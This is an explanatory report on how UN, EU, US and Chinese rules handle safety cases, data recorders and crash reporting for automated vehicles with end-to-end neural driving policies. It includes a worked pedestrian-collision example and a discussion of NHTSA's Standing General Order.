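Under Regulation 185, an authority assesses the car and also audits the manufacturer's safety management system. As part of the audit, it checks the manufacturer's safety policy for five elements, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as principles and objectives, recognition of the risks of ADS work, the organisational structure, evidence of commitment, and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety. Such an audit can establish that a named person must approve each new version of the network, but not that the approved version is good.

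In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an additional "AI management system" covering training data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring. Its supporters want to regulate AI through these processes instead of requiring AI-specific product tests and a new approval for each model update. The proposal addresses a real difficulty, since developers retrain their networks often. But a sound training process can still produce a network with a dangerous weakness that can only be found by examining the network itself.

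The rules on test methods exist because much of the evidence will come from simulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes a combination of simulation, track tests and real-world tests. The manufacturer must understand its simulation tools well enough for others to rely on the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment of June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For an end-to-end system, one of those limitations is how realistic the images are. The simulator must generate camera pixels for the network, rather than only the list of objects that some planners receive, and the network may react to a rendering flaw that no person would notice.

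An authority can also run its own tests, known as confirmatory tests, or ask for demonstrations and further audits. The same amendments clarified that the detailed rules on confirmatory track tests apply when somebody conducts or requires such tests, which suggests that an assessment can go ahead without them. Confirmatory tests are useful for a learned policy mainly because an inspector can pick a scenario that the developer has never seen. The manufacturer chose the scenarios in its safety case and may have trained the network on similar ones.

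In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or even remove the section on assessment. Until the drafters settle this, authorities may assess the same safety case in different ways.

### One branch of a safety case

The following branch, including its numbers, is invented. It concerns a robotaxi with an end-to-end policy and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles.

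| Part of the branch | Content | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The ADS is free of unreasonable risk within its ODD | All the branches together |
| Claim | Its driving does not cause collisions with pedestrians | This branch and others like it |
| Claim | At up to 40 km/h, it stops for any pedestrian who steps out at least 20 metres ahead | The argument and evidence below |
| Argument | A competent and careful driver would need 20 metres to stop | Test results suffice |
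| Argument | The simulator gives the same results as the track | Test results suffice for encounters run in both |
| Argument | The simulated encounters represent those on the road | Traffic data, strengthened by an explanation |
| Argument | The network will also stop in encounters unlike those tested | Test results do not suffice; an explanation would help most here |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated encounters and 60 track runs with a dummy, all without a collision | Test results suffice |

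The 20 metres come from the standard formula for stopping distance,

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $b$ the deceleration. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² travels 11.1 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking. Track runs can show whether the robotaxi does at least as well. If it stops in 16 metres, nobody needs to know how the network reached its decision in order to accept the measurement.

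The simulated encounters can put an upper limit on the probability of a collision without an explanation of the policy. The statistics are the same as those that give the 30 million hours needed to demonstrate a fatality rate. If $n$ independent encounters produce no collision, the probability of a collision in each is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 encounters without a collision, the limit is about one in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how often pedestrians step out in front of the car, which traffic data can show.

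The calculation assumes that the simulated encounters are a random sample of real ones. If the simulator always places the pedestrian behind a white van, a network that has learned to brake for white vans close to the kerb will pass all 3,000 encounters. The statistics would then be valid only for encounters like the simulated ones, and the network could still fail to brake on the road when a child steps out from behind a dark hedge.

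A developer could test this without looking inside the network, by simulating vans with no pedestrian and pedestrians with no van, but would have to suspect the problem first. If an explanation identified the van as the cause of the braking, the developer would know which feature to vary. If it instead identified the pedestrian's outline, and experiments confirmed this across many backgrounds, the developer would have a reason, which more test runs of the same kind could not provide, to expect the network to stop in places no test had covered.

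If the developer's software highlighted the pedestrian while the network was responding to the van, this unfaithful explanation would make the safety case look stronger, and the developer might stop testing too soon. The explanation is therefore another claim in the tree and needs its own evidence.

### How the texts treat artificial intelligence

The operative requirements do not distinguish between a learned policy and a hand-written one, so the safety case for a neural network has to meet the same benchmark, with the same kinds of evidence, as the safety case for conventional code. The draft GTR described itself as performance-based and technology-neutral. Its drafters did discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists one of their working papers, ADS-17-14, as clarifying the draft's statement on the use of AI.

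In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomed this neutrality and the prospect of fewer conflicting national rules. A requirement written for one kind of network could be out of date before it took effect.

Japan submitted a paper to the drafting group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan acknowledges that end-to-end systems have advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how these systems make decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators will struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements,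 and only then amend the regulations.

A successor group will take up the subject at its first meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its terms of reference require those proposals to be technology-neutral, so a rule for end-to-end systems alone would be difficult to write. The group could instead require every manufacturer to show what its system responds to when it brakes, which developers of modular software would find easier.

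Suppliers and carmakers may also split responsibility for explaining a driving policy. The United Kingdom has suggested approving an ADS as a separate unit, which a supplier could then sell to several carmakers. It lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits, but warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys a trained network might have to defend claims about a policy whose training data it has never seen.

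### What the draft guidance adds on evidence

A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both texts. The working party sent it to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027. It pairs passages of the regulations with explanations and examples, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it introduces no new obligations. An authority that wanted an account of a network's internal workings would have to base its request on the regulations themselves.

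The guidance is most useful on the careful-driver benchmark. Under an amendment that the drafters discussed in July 2026, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They may compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, and no approach is presumed to be better than the others. A manufacturer that uses data on human drivers must select, process and interpret them appropriately. Because this explanation concerns the benchmark, an approval authority can demand it in full without examining the neural network.

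Other evidence can come from safety performance indicators, which measure how safely an ADS operates. Some record outcomes, such as crashes and injuries. Others record precursors, such as near misses and risky behaviour, and can give warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested several indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that it would rate a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. Such indicators can show that a new version of a network follows other cars too closely, but they don't reveal the cause.

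### Disputes over the safety case

Regulators defend the approach mainly by citing the benefits of sharing rules across markets. UNECE argues that common rules prevent fragmented national approaches, give manufacturers clarity and let innovation spread safely (UN News, 2026). The British transport department adds that they lower the cost of entering markets and make it easier to deploy vehicles across borders. In the United States, AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft GTR's preference for performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

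Carmakers agree with the principle but doubt that the texts follow it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the GTR but objected to much of its detail. US law requires safety standards to be objective, and the Alliance thinks nobody can yet measure whether an automated system is equivalent to a competent and careful driver. It calls the simulation rules extremely prescriptive because some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It argues that rules on internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgment of whoever applies them, and that using outside reviewers would have the same weakness. It also sees a risk to confidential business information.

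The objection about measurement is strong, and Consumer Reports (2026), an independent consumer organisation, makes it too. It told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance wants measurable tests based on scenarios and freedom over how to meet them, whereas Consumer Reports wants both enforceable standards and independent checks of the safety case. Fixed tests alone would be a poor answer for learned policies, because a developer can train its network on any scenario the regulator publishes. An argument about untested conditions is harder to judge, but a learned policy is most likely to behave unexpectedly in those conditions.

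Consumer Reports is most critical of developers writing their own safety cases. It warns that without independent assessment, these could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough for public roads. The developer chooses the claims, designs the tests and selects the evidence. A reviewer will find it harder to notice a missing claim, such as one about cyclists at night, than to check a weak one.

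Regulation 185 partly addresses this criticism, because an authority must assess the safety case before approval and can test the car itself. The authority still starts from the developer's document and needs enough expertise to question it. The criticism applies more strongly to self-certification, where the regulator usually intervenes after sale. The Alliance is right that outside review is subjective too, but this is a weak reply because two people who judge independently can catch errors that one would miss, even without an objective measure.

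The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the texts with a reservation. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director Stefano Ammirati called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology". That description fits WP.29's plans, which include a group to amend the texts and a workshop, running until November 2028, where authorities and companies will compare their experience of applying them.

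### National rules in China and the United States

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national system. A safety case written for Regulation 185 may therefore be a useful starting point for a manufacturer in China, but it won't be enough by itself.

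In the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, proposed to require a safety case by law. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has named the safety case as a possible chapter. It opened the subject for public comment on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. The guidance could establish what a good safety case contains, but a manufacturer could still decline to write one.

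## What the vehicle must record

A safety case argues in advance how a vehicle will behave, but after a crash, investigators start with the data its recorders kept. Under the UN framework for automated vehicles, which Doherty (2021) quotes in a set of slides, this data should help to "establish the cause of any crash" and show the status of the driving system and the driver. The recording rules that followed are far better at showing that status than at establishing the cause.

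An automated vehicle can carry two recorders. The event data recorder (EDR) stores data on the vehicle's motion, seat belts and airbags in the seconds around a crash, whether a person or the automated driving system (ADS) was driving. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) stores what the ADS did and when.

### The crash recorder

An event data recorder continuously writes data to temporary memory and overwrites it moments later. UN Regulation 160 calls this "capture". The recorder saves the data only when something triggers it, usually a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag deployment. The saved record includes the vehicle's speed and whether the brakes were on, sampled twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It also includes the change in speed during the impact, sampled 100 times a second. After an airbag deployment, the recorder must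 lock the record so that later events cannot overwrite it.

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, has the same basic trigger and sampling rates. It specifies what an event data recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, but doesn't require manufacturers to do so. In December 2024 NHTSA amended the rule to lengthen the pre-crash record to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars and vans since July 2024.

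Access to the recorded data depends on national or regional law. Regulation 160, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), does not specify retrieval tools or methods. EU law allows national authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis, and the data must be anonymous. In the United States, Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a retrieval tool commercially available. The data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or another ground listed in the Act to access them.

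The trigger works badly for pedestrians. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British transport department, warn that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not set off an EDR. The physics is simple. If a car of mass $M$ hits a standing person of mass $m$ at speed $v$ and carries the person along, the car's speed changes by

$$\Delta v = \frac{m}{M+m}\,v.$$

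A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h slows by 1.8 km/h, far below the 8 km/h threshold for triggering the event data recorder (EDR). The EDR may therefore save nothing about a fatal collision unless an airbag fires or the car has a pedestrian protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet, that triggers the recorder.

### Lane keeping and the question of who was driving

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. Because control can pass back to the driver, the driver and the manufacturer may blame each other for a crash. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) began largely as a response to that dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* describes a project concerned particularly with liability and intended to record how the driver and the system interact around a critical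 event.

The recorder stores a flag when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. With each flag it stores the date, the time in whole seconds and, "as appropriate", a reason. The software version must also be identifiable. The regulation does not require the recorder to store images or other sensor data.

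National law sets how long the data are kept. Germany's road traffic act generally requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident.

### Seventeen occurrences in the EU rules

Point 9 of Annex II to the EU regulation on driverless vehicles adopts and extends this design. It lists 17 occurrences that the automated driving system must record while active. They cover activation and deactivation, exchanges with a remote operator, the start and end of emergency operation, detected collisions, triggers of the event data recorder (EDR), failures, the manoeuvre to a safe stop, the stop itself, lane changes, and intentional lane crossings. The recorder may omit the start and end of a lane change or crossing unless an emergency, a collision, an aborted lane change or an EDR trigger follows within 30 seconds.

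For each occurrence, the vehicle stores the flag, the reason ("as appropriate"), the date, the GPS position and a timestamp. The timestamp has a resolution of one second and may be off by up to one second. If several entries share a timestamp, the record must show their order.

Normal braking and pedestrian detection are not on the list of events the vehicle must record. A robotaxi could drive for an hour, stop at 20 crossings and record only two entries, one for switching the system on and one for switching it off.

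When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, unless the law requires those to be kept. A footnote recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which is plausible for a private car. A robotaxi that switched its ADS on and off 40 times a day would produce 80 timestamps daily and fill the memory in a month.

The data must survive a severe crash and the loss of the main power supply, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering. Anyone with a legal right to the data can read them through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port, using the manufacturer's instructions. If the EDR has triggered, they can also retrieve the ADS flags from the preceding 30 seconds. Each flag is marked with the time between it and the trigger instead of a date and clock time, so the reader can tell whether the ADS was driving but not when the journey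 took place.

### Images under Regulation 185

Under the DSSAD annex of UN Regulation 185, the recorder must still log time-stamped events, such as activation, leaving the ODD and fallback responses. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it must also record time-series data, including the vehicle's dynamics and sensor information, around a trigger such as a collision. In spring 2026 the drafters filled in a blank field in the annex, making visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. They made the same change to the parallel GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

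According to Chen and Hynd, the time series is meant to let regulators compare what the system did in a situation with what it should have done. A list of flags rarely allows this, because it doesn't describe the situation.

The drafters argued for much longer about whether and how to record the objects a system detects. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists two papers that the European Commission submitted on the same day in March 2025, one on object-related data and one on end-to-end systems. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were still proposing changes related to "detected objects" and the precision of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026).

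A recorder can copy the object list that a modular planner receives, but an end-to-end system may never produce one, or may produce one for a display that has little influence on the driving. Camera images can be recorded in both designs, but they don't show what the network recognised.

The drafters have not yet settled how to treat near misses. At a meeting in March 2026 they left the issue to a second phase, saying that the concept and its contribution to safety needed clarification. The European Commission had proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which for a stationary obstacle is the distance divided by the vehicle's speed. Such a trigger would capture many near misses, but the vehicle has to detect the obstacle to calculate the time. If the perception system misses a pedestrian altogether and the car passes 20 centimetres away, the trigger does not activate, even though investigators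 most need to see this kind of case.

### Recorders in the United States and China

No federal rule in the United States requires a DSSAD, but the industry has voluntary documents. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines common data formats and notes that, with no human driver, the ADS could be the only source of information about a collision. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2020) recommends 39 data elements, 14 of them new and specific to such vehicles.

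California's vehicle code requires autonomous vehicles to store, in read-only form, their autonomous technology's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be kept for three years. This requirement is broader than storing seven seconds of images because the sensor data can include lidar and radar. China also has a mandatory standard for data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD), GB 44497-2024.

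### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose an ADS is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, at dusk. A pedestrian steps into the lane 35 metres ahead. The car starts to brake 1.8 seconds later, when it has already covered 25 of those metres. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 10 metres, it hits the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 10} \approx 7.3 \text{ m/s},$$

or 26 km/h. If it had started braking after one second, it would have stopped with about 7 metres to spare.

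The EDR saves nothing, assuming no airbag or pedestrian protection device fires. The table lists the entries each DSSAD would hold. Regulation 157 applies only to motorways and similar roads closed to pedestrians, so the pedestrian in that column is someone who has left a broken-down car.

| What happened | UN Regulation 157 | EU rules, point 9 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:31:40.2: the ADS switches on | Activation, 18:31:40 | Activation, 18:31:40, GPS position | Activation, with time |
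| 18:42:05.1: the pedestrian steps out | No entry | No entry | Visible in the images, if within the camera's view |
| 18:42:06.9: braking begins | Start of emergency manoeuvre, 18:42:06, reason | Start of emergency operation, 18:42:06, GPS position, reason | Visible in the vehicle's motion data |
| 18:42:07.8: impact | Detected collision, 18:42:07 | Detected collision, 18:42:07, GPS position | Collision trigger; images from 18:42:00.8 to 18:42:14.8 |
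| 18:42:08.9: the car stops | End of emergency manoeuvre, 18:42:08 | End of emergency operation, 18:42:08, GPS position | Visible in the vehicle's motion data |

All three logs show that the ADS was on, which may decide who is liable. Chen and Hynd say, for example, that in Great Britain such a record would make the company behind the ADS liable rather than the person in the car.

The two older logs also show roughly when the car braked, but only because the braking was hard enough to count as an emergency. Even if the clock runs perfectly, events stamped 18:42:06 and 18:42:07 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds apart. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in two seconds. The older logs have no entry for the pedestrian's first step, so investigators cannot calculate the most important interval, the 1.8 seconds between that step and the braking.

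The images and motion data that Regulation 185 requires close much of this gap. An investigator can compare the frame in which the pedestrian enters the lane with the moment the car starts to slow, and conclude that the car reacted late. The images may also rule out some excuses, such as that a parked van hid the pedestrian.

None of the required entries in the table shows whether the system detected the pedestrian before 18:42:06.9. The network may have failed to detect a dark coat against a dark road, detected the person but predicted that they would step back, or classified the figure as a shadow. It may also have evaluated a swerve. The car would have moved the same way in each case, but each would need a different correction. To tell these cases apart, investigators need other material from the developer, such as the fuller recordings that some companies keep voluntarily.

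The software entry may not show exactly which network parameters a vehicle was using. Under the EU rules, the record must identify either the software versions or a software identification number that refers to the type approval. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires a new number when a change leads to a new or extended approval. Two sets of network parameters could therefore share one number if the approval did not need to change. A paper on end-to-end systems under Regulation 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains a request for the drafters to clarify what the number identifies when a developer changes the weights, calibration, preprocessing or dataset.

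### What "reason for the occurrence" can mean

The reason field's origin in Regulation 157 suggests that it requires something narrower than an explanation of the decision. The reasons that regulation spells out mostly concern changes of control: the driver steered, the driver was unavailable, or the system failed. A simple check in the software can set the right code for each. The EU rules apply the same field to driverless vehicles without defining a reason or listing any codes, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the manufacturer considerable freedom.

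A developer of a modular system can often fill the field with a real cause. If the planner contains the rule "brake hard when a pedestrian is in the path and the time to collision is below 0.75 seconds", the recorder can store "pedestrian in path, 0.72 seconds". That entry is faithful because the software executes the rule only when both conditions are met. It does not explain why the perception module reported the pedestrian so late.

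A learned policy has no such rule to copy. Its developer could fill the field in several ways:

- A program outside the network detects strong deceleration and writes "emergency braking". This is accurate, but it merely repeats the flag.
- A separate object detector finds a pedestrian at the moment of braking and writes "pedestrian". This is only an association, since the network may have braked for something else.
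- The driving model produces a sentence about its own decision, which may or may not be faithful.
- A separate safety layer overrules the network and writes "path rejected, obstacle too close". This entry is faithful, because the layer runs on a written rule.

The safety layer's entry would be the most valuable to an investigator because it would show that the learned policy had not planned to brake hard enough and that only this backup protected the pedestrian. The EU rules do not require a manufacturer to distinguish this case from braking by the network itself. The object detector's entry is the riskiest, since a reader could easily take "pedestrian" as proof that the driving network had recognised one.

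Even a perfect entry would not answer the main question, which is why the car did not brake earlier. The reason field applies only to a flagged occurrence, and nothing the vehicle had to record happened in the 1.8 seconds before it braked.

### What the recorders may leave out

Regulation 157 and point 9 of the EU rules require the vehicle to record flags and a few details about each. Neither requires it to store camera images, detected objects, predicted tracks, rejected paths, network activations (the values computed inside the network) or model weights. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left point 9 unchanged. The EDR rules cover motion, controls and restraints, and their definition of event data excludes audio and video. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the DSSAD guidance mentions vehicle dynamics and sensor information, but not activations or weights.

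The missing activations are a less serious gap because a developer can usually recompute them from the network's inputs, its weights, any memory it carried over from earlier moments, and the software that runs it. The developer needs only one copy of the weights, kept at its office, for all the cars running that version. For a network with one billion parameters at two bytes each, that copy takes up 2 gigabytes.

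The inputs take up more space. The eight cameras in the earlier example produce about 29.5 megabytes at each moment, so a 14-second window at ten moments a second would take up 4.1 gigabytes before compression. It is practical to store that much for a collision, but not for every sharp stop. Compressed images from a single camera take up far less space and work well for a human viewer, but a network may respond differently to them than to the original data.

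According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wants to explore explainability as a basis for root cause analysis and corrective action, to make the cause of a crash easier to establish.

### Disputes over storage, privacy and trade secrets

Carmakers and their suppliers have mainly disputed triggers and sampling rates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper on trucks and buses in which the industry associations OICA and CLEPA objected to using the heavy-vehicle EDR's triggers for the DSSAD. They consider one of these triggers, sudden deceleration, too sensitive for time-series data that a vehicle must store for months. They would accept a trigger from the restraint system or a new independent one, alongside a detected collision.

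If sharp braking triggers a recording, a city bus may make several recordings a day, each taking up space that a later crash might need. A stricter trigger would save space but miss cases in which a vehicle brakes late and stops just short of a person. Recordings of those cases would expose the same weakness in a learned policy as a crash would, before anyone was hurt.

The industry's case against faster sampling is weaker. For the next revision of the UN rules on event data recorders, the drafting group chose ten samples a second over two. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry objected to the burden of implementation, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. At 50 km/h, a car covers 6.9 metres between samples at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle, because recording a two-byte speed value for five seconds takes 20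 bytes at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one. New hardware and testing may cost more than the extra memory.

Privacy explains why the two recorders follow different rules. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) excludes the vehicle identification number, location, user information, date and time from the EDR's scope. A DSSAD has to record the time of each event because a court may have to know who was driving at a particular moment, but these timestamps also reveal when the owner travels. Under the draft provisions in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car's display would show when the ADS was activated or deactivated, but data protection rules would restrict access to the timestamps. All DSSAD data, whether on the vehicle or elsewhere, would also have to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard.

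Images capture people who never agreed to be recorded, including the pedestrian. The 14-second window limits the intrusion, and an injured pedestrian may have more to gain from the images than anyone else. Who can access the data therefore matters as much as whether it is stored. A rule that gives the data only to the vehicle's owner would protect the owner's privacy but keep the data from the person the vehicle hit.

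Flags, speeds and images disclose little about how a company built its system, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them. Lists of detected objects are more sensitive because they show how early a system recognises people, which an investigator of the dusk collision would also want to know. Weights are the most sensitive because a competitor could use them to copy the driving policy. A regulator could require the developer to preserve the weights without handing them over, as the EU already does with the confidential hazard analysis.

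## What must be reported and disclosed after a crash

Because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, crash reports are among NHTSA's main sources of information on how driving systems behave on the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, sets out what companies must report and how quickly. Companies must describe what happened but don't have to explain why the system drove as it did. NHTSA can ask for that explanation later, in an investigation. In the EU, a new directive will give injured people a right to evidence in court.

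### Which crashes companies must report

The order binds only the 106 companies that NHTSA currently names in it, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. It covers prototypes on public roads as well as vehicles on sale, and includes Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without the 30-second window, a company could avoid reporting a crash because the system had handed control back a moment before impact. A vehicle can also be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, its operator may have to report that collision.

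The deadline depends on the outcome and on the type of system.

| Outcome | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five calendar days | No report |
| Other crash with property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
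| Lesser damage, if the vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash, and an unverified allegation in a news story counts as notice. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for omitting from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

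Before 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's follow-up often took several days to begin. Even a five-day deadline is fast compared with the older early warning rules for vehicle defects. Under those rules, manufacturers report quarterly, only after someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, and without identifying which vehicles had automated systems.

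### What the form asks

Companies file their reports on a web form. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the 137 data fields in the form's previous version, some of which NHTSA has since dropped. Many of the fields only mark another answer as unknown or confidential, 22 record where the vehicles were hit, and none records why the system acted as it did.

The earlier example, in which a car took 1.8 seconds to start braking and struck a pedestrian at dusk, shows what NHTSA would learn. The car's operator could enter the following in the fields of the previous form.

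| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Automation system engaged? | ADS |
| Lighting | Dawn / dusk |
| Crash with | Non-motorist: pedestrian |
| Other party's movement before the crash | Crossing roadway |
| Vehicle's movement before the crash | Proceeding straight |
| Vehicle's speed before the crash | 31 mph |
| Within ODD? | Yes |
| Data available | Telematics, video |
| Is the company investigating? | Yes |
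| Narrative | Free text, up to 4,000 characters |

The entries can all be correct without revealing that the car reacted late. "Within ODD" comes closest to giving a cause, because a "no" would suggest that the system was driving in conditions it was not designed for. The answer here is "yes", which rules out that explanation and provides no other. The data entry is more useful, since NHTSA can learn from it that there is video to request. The company must also state whether it is investigating, but not what it has found.

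NHTSA's crash report includes a narrative field, in which the company describes events before, during and after the crash. The company could write that a pedestrian entered the lane and that the car braked before hitting them. Or it could write that the driving network failed to respond to a person in dark clothing for 1.8 seconds. Both would fit NHTSA's definition of the field, but only the second would give an investigator a reason to examine the network.

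NHTSA does not expect much analysis at this stage. It estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare: one hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. That is enough to read a log and watch a video, but rarely enough to find out by experiment what a learned policy was responding to.

Companies seldom add the missing analysis later. They must update a five-day report when they receive materially new information for certain fields, including the narrative, but NHTSA expects updates for only 4% of those reports on ADS crashes. According to NHTSA's guide to the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to actively seek further details. The order does not settle whether a company must update the narrative if its engineers discover that the network overlooks dark clothing. That discovery is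 arguably new information for the narrative, but the company could reply that the narrative covers the events of the crash and not their technical cause.

### What companies may keep confidential

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the narrative. In the narrative, they must bracket the words they want to protect. NHTSA receives the full text but withholds the protected parts from the public unless its chief counsel rejects the claim.

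These three fields are the most likely to help outsiders understand a learned policy. Suppose a developer installs a newly trained network in March and its cars start hitting kerbs in April. A researcher who could see the version numbers might connect the two. If the developer withholds them, the researcher sees only an increase in crashes, which is hard to interpret because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

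Consumer Reports told NHTSA in May 2026 that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential, although some technical specifications may deserve protection. This distinction is sensible, because a competitor would learn little about how to build a driving system from the statement "the car did not slow down until the pedestrian was 10 metres away", but might learn more from a description of the training data that caused the mistake. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing protected information, and that it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more.

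### The 2026 renewal

US law requires federal agencies to obtain approval from the Office of Management and Budget before collecting information of this kind. The last approval, granted in March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA requested another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on 26 May, and kept the order unchanged. Most of the 14 comments it had received supported the renewal but proposed changes.

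In its comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected to continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA counts only the time companies spend on the reports they file, although they must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it is reportable. It wants the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order, noting that one common form of the technology was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. It believes a duty of that size should come from formal rulemaking.

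NHTSA answered that reports on Level 2 systems had informed many investigations. The Alliance is right that the burden grows with the number of vehicles, but so does the number of people exposed to any shared weakness in their software. The Alliance's argument for formal rulemaking is stronger, and NHTSA already plans to turn the order into a regulation.

The Alliance also proposes shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, which it describes as the EU's practice. It cites UN Regulation 171, which covers only driver assistance. If a system steers towards a closed lane and switches off eight seconds before the car crashes, the crash would fall outside the shorter window even though the system created the danger. NHTSA kept the 30 seconds to allow for the handover of control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on.

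Consumer Reports argues that the order requires too little. The duty to report begins only when a manufacturer has notice of a crash, and a manufacturer that receives little data from its cars may not learn of one. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report crashes.

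NHTSA responded that notice can come from any source, not just the vehicle. This doesn't answer the criticism, because Ford had received none from any source in the first weeks. Under the current rule, a company that collects more data will probably report more crashes and look worse. This is less of a problem for robotaxis, whose operators watch their fleets closely, than for privately owned cars.

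Several commenters asked NHTSA to require more information in each report, including finer categories for the operational design domain, or to require reports of near misses. NHTSA refused because of the reporting burden. It describes the order as an early warning mechanism and plans to request further details when it suspects a defect. So no one asks about the cause of a crash unless NHTSA chooses to investigate it.

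### When NHTSA asks about causes

The law that allows NHTSA to issue the standing order also allows it to ask a single company specific questions, usually in a defect investigation. The investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, can proceed to a more detailed engineering analysis, and may end in a recall. The agency can demand documents, data and written answers, and the penalties for failing to respond are the same as for the standing order.

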